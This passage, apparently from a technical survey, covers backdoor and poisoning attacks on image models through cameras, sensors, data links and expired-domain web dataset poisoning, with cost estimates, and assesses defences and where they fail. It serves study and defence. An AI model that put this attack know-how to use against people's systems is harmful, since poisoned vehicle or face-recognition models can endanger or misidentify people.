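These ratings are for an attacker who wants to disrupt a vehicle, and the order could change for one who wants to plant a backdoor. The distance score measures how close the attacker must get, but not how often. A single well-timed flash can hide a pedestrian from a car, whereas planting a backdoor may take hundreds or thousands of pictures. An attacker with a roadside lamp would have to keep using it, while a device wired into the data link, once installed, could mark pictures for as long as the car was on the road.

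The impact score has a similar problem. Laser stripes at random heights are enough to disrupt an object detector, but a backdoor attacker needs a pattern that the model can recognise later and that appears with the right class.

Who owns the camera also matters. Having to get within ten centimetres of a camera is a serious obstacle when it is inside someone else's car, but a person who contributes pictures from their own phone can take the phone apart without hurrying or hiding. Kühr and colleagues didn't rate that situation because their survey covers attacks on autonomous vehicles.

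### Five places where companies collect pictures

An attacker's chances depend on who controls the scene, the camera, the files and the labels, and on whether the attacker can later show the trigger to the finished system. The table shows typical arrangements, though companies differ.

| Setting | Scene | Camera | Files | Labels | Can the attacker return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving fleet | Anyone by the road | Car's owner, with brief access for renters and mechanics | Company | Company's annotators | Yes, on public roads |
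| Face enrolment | Person enrolling, or whoever controls the lighting | Operator of the system | Operator | Name given at enrolment | Usually, by walking up to the camera |
| Fixed surveillance | Anyone who passes | Operator or leasing company | Operator or leasing company | Employees or contractors | Yes, at the same spot |
| Crowdsourced photographs | Contributor | Contributor | Contributor, until upload | Often the contributor | Only if the attacker can find a system that uses the model |
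| Robot demonstrations | Operator, or anyone at the site | Company or laboratory | Company or laboratory | Operator, through the recorded movements | Only if the robot works somewhere the attacker can reach |

Anyone can alter the scenes that a driving fleet records, but an attacker controls little else. Pictures of an altered sign may never enter the training set, and if they do, the annotators will label them correctly. The attacker also cannot directly find out whether the company used the pictures. The only test is to wait for a new version of the software, put a yellow note on a stop sign and see what passing cars do, which would be dangerous and might attract attention.

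Face enrolment requires far fewer pictures, because each person may provide only a handful, and someone who controls the room can light all of them. Activating the backdoor is also simple, since these systems examine whoever stands in front of them. However, as with the LED attack, the attacker can't create a backdoor if the system stores templates and never retrains its model.

A fixed surveillance camera removes one of the main difficulties with physical triggers, because an object placed on the same paving stone always appears at nearly the same pixels. An attacker can therefore use a trigger that depends on position without touching the camera, and return to the same spot to activate the backdoor. A backdoor planted this way might not work on other cameras, and the model could also learn the unchanging background.

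Surveillance companies may give several groups of people access. Flock sells licence-plate readers and has cameras in thousands of US communities. According to 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*, which is based on training material that Flock exposed by accident, workers in the Philippines review and classify its footage, and the company finds its overseas workers through the freelance platform Upwork. A dishonest worker could carry out a dirty-label attack without editing any image files by mislabelling pictures in which an accomplice carries a chosen object.

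In *Creepy Reality Behind the License Plate Cameras in Your Town*, Benn Jordan, a YouTuber who investigated the cameras with security researchers, describes accessing stored footage and finding pictures of himself. His access shows that an outsider could read the footage, but altering it would take a further step, which the article doesn't describe. The towns that use the cameras don't have full control of them either, because Flock leases them out and operates them.

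A contributor to a crowdsourced collection has the most control during data collection, so they usually don't need a capture-stage attack. It is easier to take an ordinary picture, add the trigger in an image editor and upload the result. A physical trigger makes more sense if the collecting app accepts only pictures taken directly with the phone's camera, or if reviewers look for signs of editing. Activating the backdoor later is less certain, because contributors may not know which products will use the data.

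An operator who records robot demonstrations controls both the scene and the label, as with the blue cup. But a remote operator who only steers the arm can't put a cup on the table, unless the arm can fetch one or someone at the site helps. An attacker may also find it difficult to return and activate the backdoor once the robot is in a customer's factory. They could avoid this by choosing a trigger object common in factories, but then they couldn't control when the backdoor activates.

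### Cheaper ways to do the same thing

An attacker who wants to influence a model trained on web pictures can often buy access to its training data. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can register it and put new pictures at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because later users see different pictures from the ones the dataset's makers collected.

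Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the pictures in each of ten datasets. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million pictures, that is about 40,800 pictures at roughly 0.15 cents each. Collecting the list for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

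At the rate assumed earlier for a driving fleet, ten frames per pass and 100 passes a day, collecting 40,800 frames would take about 41 days. The frames would show only a few signs, and the trigger would have to stay in place the whole time. The fleet's dataset would also be much smaller, so each frame would make up a larger share of it, but the difference in cost and effort is still very large.

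Buying domains also helps with the label problem. The attacker can't edit the captions but can choose which pictures to replace. If a picture is captioned "speed limit sign", the attacker can replace it with a picture of a stop sign with a yellow note on it, and the dataset's existing caption becomes the false label.

To test how much harm such replacements could do, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in a local copy of LAION-400M, so that nobody else received the altered pictures. They trained a model on this copy to match pictures with text, and it gave the attacker's chosen label to a particular picture 60% of the time. This shows that an attacker can influence a model trained on 400 million pictures without controlling any captions. The particular picture had no trigger, however, so the 60% isn't an attack success rate for a backdoor.

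They also describe a way to poison datasets built from Wikipedia. The site saves copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before the next copy. Moderators may reverse the edit within minutes, but it stays in the saved copy. This requires only brief access, whereas a capture-stage attacker may have to keep a trigger in place for weeks.

Neither method reaches private data, so attacking at capture could be the better route there. A car company that trains on its own footage or a building that collects its own enrolment pictures has no expired domains for an attacker to buy. If the files are also well protected, the scene in front of the camera may be the only thing an outsider can change.

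Even then, the attacker might not need a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, argue that an evasion attack requires less of the attacker because it needs no access to training. Evasion patterns that work on many pictures typically change 2% to 10% of the input. They therefore call backdoors with triggers that large pointless, which would include the pair of sunglasses that covers 6% of a face picture.

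This comparison leaves out what the trigger looks like. An evasion patch usually has a strange, carefully calculated pattern, and designing it often requires access to the victim's model or a similar one. A backdoor can make a model respond to ordinary sunglasses, as in Wenger and colleagues' tests. An attacker who has to walk past a guard might well consider an ordinary-looking trigger worth the extra work.

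Some models also have weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn false shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention earlier research in which adding a tennis ball or antlers to a picture made a classifier mislabel it. An attacker who found such a shortcut could use it without poisoning anything, but would have to accept whatever wrong answer the model gave.

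Planting a backdoor could still become easier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that an attacker's effort and risk grow roughly in proportion to the number of poisoned examples, since each extra account or device takes work and may attract attention. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough for some simple kinds of model. The proof doesn't cover whether a data filter would detect that example. An attacker with only a camera is also limited to examples that a real scene could produce, so one photograph may not be enough in practice.

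To activate a backdoor, an attacker often has no easier option than placing the trigger in the scene. A car or a door camera takes its own pictures, and the attacker usually can't send it a file.

### The incident record

There appears to be no documented case, outside research, of anyone poisoning a training set through a camera. Few cases of hidden backdoors of any kind have been documented either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no public case of a backdoor attack on a model in commercial use. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues reported that hidden triggers were not appearing in the wild.

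Fernández Llorca and colleagues found no reports of poisoning incidents involving vehicles in the media or in earlier research. They graded attacks from level I, a demonstration on a task unrelated to driving, to level IV, a reported vulnerability in a car on the road. Five of the six kinds of poisoning or backdoor attack in their overview reached only level II, meaning researchers had tested them on a relevant task but not in a vehicle. The sixth, a backdoor in lane detection, reached level III with a small test vehicle.

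Carlini and colleagues looked for split-view poisoning by searching two web datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one dataset, a single domain matched, and it belonged to a company showing advertisements. They found no match in the other, although they checked only a few thousand of the millions of domains with altered pictures.

Simpler kinds of poisoning have happened. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which practitioners reported poisoning incidents. Reese and colleagues describe spammers who gradually shifted what Gmail's filter treated as spam. Kakkad and colleagues describe a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations and began posting harmful messages within 24 hours, after users sent it similar ones. The spammers and Twitter users needed no access to stored files, because the systems learned from whatever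 people sent them. In that respect they resemble an attacker who controls only what a camera sees. But neither group planted a hidden trigger, and the effects were visible without one.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The research programme behind Reese and colleagues' report used its detectors to test models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. But a backdoor planted through a car maker's cameras would be in a private model that outsiders can't examine. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that backdoors are easy to overlook. If the attacker used only real objects and honest labels, an investigator who opened the training set would find unedited, correctly labeled photographs of speed-limit signs, some with yellow notes on them.

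## Which defences work when the trigger is already in the recorded image?

Checking stored files won't reveal a trigger that was in the scene or the signal before the camera saved the picture. A defender can try to stop the trigger at the sensor or on the wiring, look for its effects in the dataset, limit how much one source of pictures can influence the model, or repair the trained model, but each approach misses some attacks.

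### Breaking up stripes at the sensor

Many car image sensors already suppress flicker from LED signs and headlights, usually with proprietary algorithms, according to Kühr and colleagues. One common method is a longer exposure, which also gives an attacker less control over the stripes, according to Sayles and colleagues. With a 1/90-second exposure, the 300-microsecond flash from the earlier example would affect about 760 rows but last for less than 3% of each row's exposure, so the stripe would hardly show unless the lamp was very bright.

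Multi-exposure HDR can also help against a steady beam. Kühr and colleagues pointed a laser rangefinder into a camera from just below a stop sign ten metres away. An object detector missed the sign with HDR off and found it with HDR on.

Domeke and colleagues showed that pulsed light can make the exposures merged into one image inconsistent with each other. They also tested a defence that discards the inconsistent exposure before merging. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases, rejected no clean ones, and reduced the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. However, they tested only night scenes with three exposures, in their own software rather than a commercial camera.

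Randomised readout, another defence in Kühr and colleagues' survey, exposes the sensor's rows in random order. This scatters the stripes instead of fading them, because the rows that catch a flash are no longer next to each other. Suppose a flash reaches 30 rows of a 1,080-row picture, which the training software shrinks to 224 rows. The flash would leave a band about six rows high in the normal order, but nearly 30 separate lines in random order. Most of those lines would have about a fifth of the band's brightness, because each final row averages almost five original ones.

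A simpler version keeps the rows in order but starts each picture at a random row, so the band stays intact and only its vertical position changes. This would hinder an attacker who has to hit one traffic light in the image. It might not stop a backdoor if the attacker's training images contained stripes at every vertical position.

A global shutter prevents stripes, but Köhler and colleagues point out that the attacker's light still reaches the sensor and can blind it. Global-shutter cameras also cost more. Adding a second camera is of limited use because the system has to work out which camera to trust when they disagree.

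Existing cameras could use software instead. Köhler and colleagues attached a small stripe detector to the first layer of an object detection network, which responds to simple visual features. They trained it on driving video overlaid with stripes from one surveillance camera. The detector correctly classified 98.8% to 99.6% of 3,560 test frames, depending on the network used, and barely affected running time. Comparing each frame with the previous one was much less reliable. With the threshold set to avoid false alarms, one such comparison caught every attempt to blind the camera but only 6.55% of stripe attacks.

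The stripe detector raised up to 11 false alarms. If half of the test frames were clean, that is about one every five seconds of video at 30 frames a second. This would be a nuisance in a moving car, but a dataset owner could discard those frames. However, nobody has tested the detector on a training set that contains striped triggers, and stripes from other cameras may look different.

All these measures target light that changes quickly, so they do nothing about a steady laser spot, glowing ink or a pair of sunglasses. Kühr and colleagues also mention running the raw image through different processing pipelines as a defence. This could weaken a pattern tuned to one image signal processor, but large objects would survive every pipeline.

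### Detecting radio interference with covered pixels

Many image sensors have some pixels under an opaque cover. The camera uses them to measure its own background signal, which it subtracts from the picture. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used these pixels to detect radio interference. Nothing in the scene can change their values, but interference that disturbs a row of the picture also disturbs the covered pixels in that row.

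The most effective measure tested was the standard deviation of the covered pixels' values, which averaged 1.5 without interference and 40 with it. The detector raises an alarm when the standard deviation exceeds a threshold, which has to be set separately for each sensor model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the check on four CMOS sensors. When they set the threshold so that misses and false alarms were equally common, both error rates were between 0.9% and 4.2%. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen frame with interference scores higher than one without, was between 0.980 and 0.996. Guessing would give 0.5. The check took 0.000135 seconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi. A neural network was nearly perfect at the same task but took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

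Most commercial sensors don't let users read the covered pixels, so the researchers imitated them by covering ordinary pixels with opaque material. Manufacturers would have to provide access before the method could be widely used. The researchers kept the antenna within 20 cm of the sensor. They don't expect the method to carry over directly to CCD sensors, where interference can target individual pixels. An attacker who can time the signal that precisely might pause it while the camera reads out the covered pixels.

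Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker has almost no chance of avoiding detection for a full second of video. At a miss rate of 2.7% per frame and 30 frames a second, they calculate the chance as:

`0.027^30 = 8.7 * 10^-48`

This calculation assumes the misses are independent, but a signal weak enough to escape detection in one frame would probably escape it in the next. It is also less relevant to planting a backdoor, because the attacker doesn't need an unbroken run of undetected frames. If the detector misses 2.7% of 10,000 triggered frames, about 270 remain in the dataset. A company would be safer discarding the whole recording after repeated alarms than removing only the frames that set them off.

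### Authenticating the data link

Covered pixels offer less protection against triggers added after the data leaves the sensor. Oyama and colleagues injected their trigger into the wiring, and a device there could leave the covered pixels' values unchanged. In the research they surveyed, Kühr and colleagues found no countermeasure that directly matched an attack on this wiring.

Cryptography has a standard tool for the job, the message authentication code. The sensor and the processor share a secret key, and the sensor uses it to calculate a short tag for every frame:

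`tag = MAC(key, frame number, pixel data)`

The processor recalculates the tag from the data it receives and rejects the frame if the tags differ. An attacker who changes the data can't calculate a matching tag without the key. The frame number prevents the attacker from resending an old frame. An ordinary checksum is no substitute because anyone can recalculate it after changing the data.

A message authentication code would detect Oyama and colleagues' mark, a substituted video, or rows that went missing on the way to the processor, but not interference that reached the signal before the sensor digitised it, because the sensor would calculate the code from the altered values.

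The code also can't repair a damaged frame, so an attacker could still interfere with the link until the processor rejected every frame. That could be dangerous in a moving car, but a training set would only lose some pictures.

### What a signed photograph proves

The C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) standard can protect a picture after the camera has finished processing it. It lets cameras and editing software attach a signed record of the picture's origin and editing history.

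A camera that supports the standard holds a private key. When it creates a photograph, it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the image data. It puts the hash in a record with other information, such as the device that took the picture, and signs the record:

`signature = sign(private key, record with hash(image))`

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one pixel, the image no longer matches the hash in the record. Editing software that supports the standard can add a new signed record that lists the changes.

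A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the picture since the camera signed it, but not that the scene or the sensor was free from interference. If a flickering lamp puts stripes across a face, the stripes are already in the image when the camera calculates the hash, so the signature is valid. The same is true for a photo of a speed-limit sign with a yellow note on it.

| How the trigger enters | Does a code on the sensor link expose it? | Does a signature on the file expose it? |
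|---|---|---|
| Object, laser spot or flickering lamp | No | No |
| Radio interference before the signal becomes numbers | No | No |
| False data on the link | Yes | No |
| Tampered image signal processor | No | No, if the camera signs afterwards |
| Edit to the stored file | No | Yes |

An image-scaling attack on the raw data could also pass the check, because the camera would sign the ordinary-looking large picture and the hidden one would appear only when the training software shrank it. More simply, a dishonest contributor could edit a picture, display it on a monitor and photograph the screen with a camera that signs its pictures.

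Faults inside the camera can also make a signature misleading. In September 2025, Nikon suspended the signing service for its Z6III camera after a user showed that the multiple-exposure mode could blend in a picture from elsewhere and that the camera would then sign the result. The cryptography itself worked as intended.

Signatures still make the simplest attacks harder. If a dataset accepts only signed, unedited photographs, a contributor can't add a white square in an image editor and upload the result. The dataset owner has to check the signature before resizing the photograph, because resizing changes the pixels.

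### Searching the dataset and the model

Several defences look for statistical signs of a backdoor instead of checking where a picture came from. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* tests four of them on models with everyday objects as triggers:

- Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that makes a model give the same answer for any picture. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor.
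- Spectral Signatures looks for training pictures that produce unusual patterns inside the model.
- Activation Clustering sorts training pictures by which parts of the network respond to them, on the assumption that triggered pictures will form a separate group.
- STRIP blends each new picture with random clean ones. A strong trigger should keep producing the same answer, whereas the answer for an ordinary picture should change.

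Wenger and colleagues ran the tests on backdoored face recognition models at a poisoning rate of 25%. The figures for Neural Cleanse show the share of backdoored models it flagged, and the others show the share of triggered pictures each defence found:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
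| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Finding 45% of the poisoned pictures hardly weakens the attack. When the researchers removed the pictures that Spectral Signatures flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points. Removing 43% of the roughly 143 triggered pictures in the main experiments would leave about 82, or at least 16% of the remaining dataset. Most of the trigger objects worked well at poisoning rates of 15% to 25%.

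Activation Clustering could even raise the poisoning rate, because it also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean pictures. If it flagged 47% of the triggered pictures and 66% of the clean ones, deleting every flagged picture would raise the rate from 25% to about 34%.

Wenger and colleagues attribute these failures to how networks represent real objects. A network trained on ordinary photographs can already represent sunglasses and scarves, so a triggered picture activates many of the same neurons as a clean one. The correlation between the two sets of activations ranged from 0.33 to 0.86. An artificial block of pixels is more likely to produce a distinct response.

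Neural Cleanse searches for small changes, so it can miss a physical trigger such as a bandana, which covers much of the face. STRIP blends images together, which makes physical triggers faint, so the model's answer changes as it would for an ordinary picture.

The high poisoning rate may also have contributed. With ten people in the dataset, the target had about 43 clean training pictures, compared with 143 triggered pictures of other people labelled as the target. Most of the target's class was therefore poisoned, and a method that looks for outliers could easily pick out the clean pictures instead. The defences might do better at a lower poisoning rate. They could also do worse against correctly labelled poisoned pictures, since a photograph of the target in sunglasses belongs in the target's class.

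### Training a separate model for each contributor

*Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* proposes a defence that doesn't need to recognise the trigger. The dataset owner records who supplied each picture and trains a separate model for each contributor, using that contributor's pictures and labels plus everyone else's pictures without their labels. The models then vote on each new picture.

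Suppose five contributors each label the training data for a separate model, and one of them puts patches on pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". Only the model trained on that contributor's labels learns to associate the patch with "speed limit". The other four should still classify a patched stop sign correctly and outvote it.

Dawson and colleagues tested a defence in which five models vote on each image's label. They used images of German traffic signs and simulated five contributors, one of whom supplied 10% of the training images, all with a digital trigger and a false label. An ordinary model trained on the combined dataset classified 0.48% of triggered test images correctly, while the five voting models classified 97.59% correctly.

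On clean images, the ordinary model's accuracy was 93.50% and the voting models' was 98.06%. The voting models used a different network and training method, which probably explains part of that gap but can't explain the much larger gap on triggered images.

The defence worked almost as well when three of the five contributors were dishonest, with about 97% accuracy on triggered images. Each of the three used a different trigger to produce a different wrong answer, so any one trigger fooled only one model. If all three had used the same trigger and the same wrong answer, they could have won a simple majority vote.

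The defence assumes that the attacker's false rule reaches only one contributor's labeled data. A trigger in the scene can easily break this assumption. Suppose five drivers contribute pictures, and all pass the same speed-limit sign with a yellow note on it. All five sets of labeled data then link the note with "speed limit", even though every driver is honest. A tampered camera model that several contributors bought could have the same effect, as could a dishonest annotator who labels everyone's pictures.

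Correct labels may also help a backdoor spread between models. For the traffic signs, Dawson and colleagues used FixMatch, in which a model labels other contributors' pictures when it is confident, then trains on those labels. If the attacker has patched a stop sign and labeled it "speed limit", the other models will probably label it "stop" and learn to ignore the patch. But if the attacker has put a note on a speed-limit sign, the other models will correctly label it "speed limit" and could learn to link the note with that label, even if their own contributors never photographed a note.

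Dawson and colleagues tested only false labels, so this is a prediction based on how the method works. The effect could also be weak when the sign itself is easy to recognise.

A dataset owner could group pictures by place instead of by contributor, so that a trigger at one junction would appear in only one group's labeled data. Grouping pictures by camera model and software version could guard against tampered cameras. Neither grouping covers both attacks, and the owner may not know which to expect. Training on the unlabeled pictures with FixMatch could still spread a clean-label backdoor between groups, but leaving those pictures out would give each model less to learn from. More groups also require more computation, since every model has to process every new picture.

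### Repairing a model without closing the backdoor

If a defender discovers the trigger, one remedy is to train the model further on triggered pictures with correct labels. Other repair methods don't require knowing the trigger. Defenders usually judge a repair by whether the original trigger still works, but Abad, Franch and colleagues argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) that this test can miss much of the problem.

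For each backdoored model, they calculated how the trigger shifts the model's features, or internal description of a picture, on average:

`direction = mean features with trigger - mean features without trigger`

They then looked for other small changes to a picture that would move its features in the same direction and make the model give the attacker's answer. They call these alternative triggers.

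In one check, they moved the features of 100 clean pictures in this direction without changing the pictures. The average probability of the attacker's answer rose from 7% to about 90% after 60% of the usual shift, and to nearly 100% after the full shift. Moving the features in this direction therefore reproduces much of the original trigger's effect on the model.

Abad and colleagues next applied two repair methods to backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10. BAN, which trains the model further while disturbing its neurons, reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 9% and 21%, where random guessing would give 10%. Alternative triggers still worked 74% to 87% of the time. NAD, which trains the model to imitate a clean model's internal responses, reduced the original triggers' success rates to 10% or less, but alternative triggers still worked 63% to 85% of the time.

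These results are a good reason not to call a model safe just because one trigger has stopped working. They are weaker evidence that the original backdoor survived, because small calculated changes can also fool models that never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues did not run the same search on clean models, so it's unclear how much of the 63% to 87% comes from this kind of ordinary evasion. Their search favours changes that follow the backdoor's direction, but that alone doesn't rule it out.

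The alternative triggers are also unsuitable for an attacker who controls only the scene, because each is a pattern of pixel changes calculated for a single picture. The study therefore doesn't show that an attacker could replace a pair of sunglasses with a different object after the model has been repaired. Dao and colleagues' results with a fake beard give more reason to worry about that, since similar objects often activated the same backdoor.

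Abad and colleagues see one advantage for defenders, who can detect a backdoor by finding any change that reliably activates it, even if it isn't the original trigger. To test for a physical trigger such as sunglasses, a defender could photograph many kinds on many people and check whether the model keeps giving one person's name, but they would first have to suspect sunglasses. The same photographs, correctly labeled, could then help retrain the model.
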